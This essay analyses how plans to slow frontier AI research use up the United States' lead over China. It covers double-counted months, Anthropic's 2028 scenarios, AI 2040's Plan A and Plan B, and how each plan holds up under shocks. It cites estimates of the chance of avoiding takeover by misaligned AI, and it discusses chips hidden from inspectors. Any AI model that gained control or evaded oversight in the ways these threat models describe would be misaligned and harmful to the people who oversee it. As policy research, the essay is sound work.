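A measure uses up the capability gap only if it slows frontier research. A lab can build a more secure data centre while it trains models at full speed, which costs money but doesn't shrink the gap. A plan that counts the full length of every measure against the gap therefore overstates how much of it the measures need. A plan can also count the same people twice. If a lab moves 300 of its 900 capability researchers to safety work, the plan can't also rely on all 900 to rebuild the lead.

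AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes a complementary check called scenario scrutiny, which means writing a detailed, plausible story in which the plan succeeds. Writing the story helps expose missing steps, such as who would notice that China was catching up, while adding up the lead each measure needs shows whether the plan relies on more lead than the country has. Larsen (2026) argues in *Plan A* that nobody has publicly worked through any rival proposal in nearly as much depth, so the others are more likely to contain hidden contradictions. This argument seems right, though Larsen has an interest in the comparison as the lead author of *AI 2040*.

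### Counting the same months twice

Suppose a government has a seven-month lead in AI capability. It plans to halt frontier research for six months, spend four months on lab security while research runs at reduced speed, and then negotiate from a position of strength.

| Measure | Effect on the capability gap | Months needed |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | Spends it | 6 |
| Four months of security work | Spends some of it | 0 to 4 |
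| Talks from a position of strength | Needs some to remain | 3 |
| Total | | 9 to 13 |

"A position of strength" isn't measured in months, so the three months for the talks is an assumption. Each measure fits within the seven-month lead on its own, but together they don't. The pause and the security work, done one after the other, take up to ten months, so China could be three months ahead when the talks begin.

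How much lead the security work loses depends on the normal speed of American research. If that is 1.9 times China's speed, halving it leaves 0.95 times China's speed, and four months at that rate lose only 0.2 months of lead. If it is 1.4 times, halving it leaves 0.7 times, and the same four months lose 1.2 months, which is more than the one month left after the pause.

The government could instead do the security work during the pause. The two measures would then use six months of the lead and leave about one, which is still too little for the talks. The weights would also be poorly protected for the first four months of the pause.

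If the country's bargaining power in the talks comes from chips, it survives a pause that uses up its lead in capabilities. The country can keep buying chips during the pause, so its power to grant or refuse licences for them is as strong at the end as at the beginning.

Compute can also be double counted. The government probably expects its chips to restore the gap afterwards, but it might also offer some of them in the talks. With 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, a leading American lab would need at least 6.7 months to regain six months of lead. If a deal let the Chinese lab rent enough chips to cut that advantage to two times, American research would be only 1.4 times as fast as Chinese research, and the recovery would take 14 months. A planner should therefore calculate the recovery time as if any chips on offer had already been handed over.

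The last step is to consider how the plan would change if each part of the lead were lost. Without the compute lead, the government could still pause once, but the gap wouldn't recover afterward, and the United States would have no leverage in talks that relied on chips. Losing the lead in know-how would shorten the gap to about 5.6 months, so even the parallel version of the plan would end with the United States slightly behind. Losing researchers or revenue would take longer to have an effect, mainly by making it harder to recover the gap.

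### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028, one in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and another in which the two countries are nearly level.

Several safety measures depend on the 12-to-24-month lead. It would give democracies time to set rules for AI, and it would reduce the pressure on companies to release models before testing them properly. It would also help defenders find software flaws first. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic thinks talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has "a large capabilities advantage".

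This plan depends most on compute. Anthropic calls it "an essential input on each front of the competition" and says that talent, data and better algorithms are irrelevant without enough of it. In the second scenario, the United States fails to protect its compute lead. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China deploys them faster, which gives it an economic and military advantage. Chinese military hackers get into more foreign infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread abroad using older chips, which China can spare because American chips serve much of its home market.

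The gap in the bad scenario is roughly the current one. The measured gap is five to seven months, so the United States is five to 19 months short of the lead that Anthropic's measures need. The loopholes in chip controls therefore have to be closed, and distillation stopped, before the other measures can rely on the results.

The earlier formula for a lead in know-how gives a rough estimate of the compute this would take. If both sides' compute grows 2.5-fold a year and nothing leaks, a lasting 12-month lead requires 2.5 times the rival lab's research compute, and a 24-month lead requires 6.25 times. The present edge, estimated at 3.5 times, would support a lead of about 16 months. The lower end of Anthropic's target is therefore plausible if copying stops, but the upper end would require nearly twice the present edge.

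Most of these measures only need the lead to exist, so they can all rely on the same one. A problem arises if the United States also uses up that lead by slowing down. In his later essays on pacing, Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities. Unless China slowed down too, a one-year delay would use up all of a 12-month lead or half of a 24-month one. Anthropic's paper gives no figure for how much of the lead the United States could give up this way before it hurt the talks.

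The talks with China might not need a large capability gap. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal. Chips are the most obvious thing to throttle. If Salib is right, a planner should list the talks under compute, which would also leave more of the capability gap available for slowing down.

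### Plan A and Plan B

*AI 2040* compares several ways the United States could respond as AI approaches superintelligence. In Plan A, which it recommends, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. They declare their chips, inspect each other's data centres and pause new training runs, although existing models keep running. Research resumes in 2030, almost all of it public. By 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and its developers stop making it more capable until they understand how to align it. In 2040 they carefully resume work towards superintelligence.

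Once Plan A begins, it needs almost no American lead in capability or know-how. Public research reveals the methods, and dozens of companies around the world catch up. AI Futures Project doesn't expect whoever wins the race "to have much of a lead" or to slow down alone. Compute still matters most but, as in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the plan depends on inspectors being able to count the chips.

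*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes how the count would work. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would declare them first. Within a year, inspectors would account for every company with over 0.001% of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents, and each government would be confident that the other was hiding no more than about 1%. These figures imply a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents, so 1% would be about 2.8 million, more than China's entire estimated stock at the end of 2025.

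Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives a slightly different figure, with inspectors finding 98.5% of existing chips. It reports the project's estimate that a secret programme using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Much of the plan's safety depends on that estimate, because 1.5% of existing chips is still a very large number.

The American lead does have one use in Plan A, where the United States would in effect exchange it for China's consent. Scott Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten post, thinks China might agree partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. A tie would be worth much less to China if it had already caught up by 2029, though both governments might still fear losing control of AI.

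Alexander calls joint regulation with China the "linchpin" of the plan and considers how it might fail. The agreement could collapse, as some arms control treaties have. Russia suspended New START, its nuclear treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms could also make cheating too easy to hide, as they could under the draft treaty.

Each country would put its new data centres within easy reach of the other's military, as a safeguard in case the agreement collapsed. China would build in Canada, and the United States would build in Mongolia. If the agreement broke down, the Americans and Canadians would try to seize the Chinese chips, and China would destroy them first. If the chips were not destroyed, a collapse could be very dangerous. In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, around 200 times the total implied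 for 2029. Tom Davidson calls this "dry tinder", because developers could quickly switch those chips to research on more powerful AI. Larsen suggests working out a version of Plan A that limits compute instead of algorithms, which might also be easier to enforce.

Plan B is for use only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race. The United States would then develop AI "as slowly as possible without losing to China", as Lifland puts it, while trying to slow China down. The capability gap carries the most weight here, and the plan includes sabotage to widen it. Hamamoto reproduces Lifland's median estimates for the different plans:

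| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of a takeover | Time gained over a race | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 5 years | 72% |
| B: sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 1 to 2 years | 50% |
| C+: domestic regulation and export controls | 1.5 years | 6 months | 45% |
| C: the leading lab spends some of its lead | 1.1 years | 1 month | 40% |
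| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | | 25% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. By these estimates, using up some of the existing lead gains only about a month but raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points. Most of that improvement probably comes from more effort on safety, since one extra month could hardly account for it.

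If the American lead disappeared under Plan B, the United States would have to work at least as fast as China, which would mean racing again. Even with a lead, the plan ends badly in the scenario, where by 2031 sabotage has become physical and the president must choose between handing power to AI systems and moving towards war. The AI Futures Project also warns that a government could easily adopt the sabotage without the slowdown.

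Lifland wants the United States to pause research before it negotiates, so trying Plan A first uses up some of the lead that Plan B needs. If the United States starts seven months ahead and the talks fail after six months, its lead will be down to about one month, or four if China has been working at half its usual pace. A government that wants to keep Plan B available should decide beforehand how small its lead can get before it ends the pause.

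Plan B also provides no backup if an agreement breaks down years later. By then, public research would have let the other developers catch up, so the United States would have no capability lead left to use.

### Four shocks

The table shows how four shocks would affect the main measures in each plan. The marks are judgements that assume Anthropic's larger lead already exists. The Plan A rows for inspections and hidden chips also assume that the agreement is in force.

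| Measure | Rests on | Export controls loosened | Weights stolen | Large efficiency gain published | Taiwan's chip supply interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: time to set rules | Capability gap | Fails | Fails | Holds | Weakens |
| Anthropic: less pressure to skip safety tests | Capability gap | Fails | Fails | Holds | Weakens |
| Anthropic: talks with China | Capability gap | Fails | Fails | Holds | Weakens |
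| Plan A: China's consent | China's fear of losing | Weakens | Weakens | Holds | Fails in a war |
| Plan A: inspections | Chips that inspectors can count | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails in a war |
| Plan A: keeping hidden chips harmless | A small hidden stock | Holds | Weakens | Fails | Fails in a war |
| Plan B: developing AI slowly | Capability gap | Fails | Fails | Holds | Weakens |
| Plan B: slowing China | China's shortage of chips | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Holds |

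Anthropic's three measures have identical rows because they depend on the same lead, so together they provide much less protection than they seem to. If each had an independent 20% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 0.8%. But if all three fail whenever the lead disappears, and there is a 20% chance that it does, the chance of all three failing is at least 20%.

Suppose looser export controls cut the leading American lab's edge in research compute from 3.5-fold to twofold. The lead it could maintain without leaks would fall from 16 months to nine, which is below Anthropic's minimum. Leaks would probably get worse too, because Anthropic notes that distillation takes some compute. Inspections under Plan A would be largely unaffected, since legal sales leave records that smugglers avoid leaving. Rhodium's scenarios suggest that the compute ratio would change over several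 years, so a government would have time to reverse the policy.

If a model's weights were stolen, the same measures would fail as with looser controls, but within days. The United States would keep its chips, but rebuilding a 12-month lead from zero could take from about one year to almost three, depending on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Under Plan A, connections between monitored data centres and the outside world would be so slow that copying a model's weights through them would take decades. A theft before the agreement would do more harm, because China would have less reason to accept a tie.

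Suppose someone openly publishes a method that cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of ten. Both the United States and China could use it, so the American lead would change little, but the method would weaken fixed limits on compute. Under Plan A, 2.8 million hidden H100-equivalents could do the work of 28 million. Such a discovery would spread faster if research were public. This is one reason the AI Futures Project wants progress to come from larger data centres, which governments can switch off. Under Plan B, saboteurs would have to disable 90% of China's chips just to offset the gain.

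The Taiwanese company TSMC runs one of the few factories able to make advanced AI chips. **An interruption to the chip supply from Taiwan** would shrink the American compute lead gradually, because existing data centres would keep running. At the end of 2025, the United States had an estimated stock of about 14.4 million H100-equivalents and China had 1.9 million, a ratio of 7.6. In a worst case, where the United States could add no more chips while Huawei added 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the first year and three million in the second, the ratio would fall to 4.2 and then to 2.3. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the United States has factories of its own and those Huawei figures are generous. If an earthquake caused the interruption, the two countries could continue their inspections, but a war over Taiwan would probably end any agreement between them.

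### Signs of a weak plan

The easiest warning sign to spot is a lead stated without a unit. Anthropic gives a range in months for the overall lead it wants, but the "large capabilities advantage" it wants for talks could mean six months or two years. A reader should be able to tell which tests produced a figure in months, or which chips were counted in a ratio.

A reviewer can also search a plan for every use of the same number. If "seven months" appears in the chapters on pausing, security and diplomacy, the planners may have given the whole lead to each. They should subtract the time each measure uses, including the weeks it would take to notice that something had gone wrong, and show how much remains.

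Many plans also leave out how anyone would monitor the lead. Analysts can update chip estimates every quarter, but they can measure the capability gap only when Chinese developers release models. Moonshot has been releasing a major model about every six months, so a three-month pause could begin and end without a new Moonshot release. Following all the leading Chinese developers would help, though it wouldn't reveal models they keep private.

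A reader can't check a plan that says only "America should use its lead to slow down and negotiate". A better version would commit the government to a two-month pause that begins only if private tests show the best Chinese model is at least six months behind. It would name the agency that repeats the tests each month and set the gap at which research resumes. It would also list the chip licences negotiators could offer and reserve enough compute to rebuild the lead if the talks failed.
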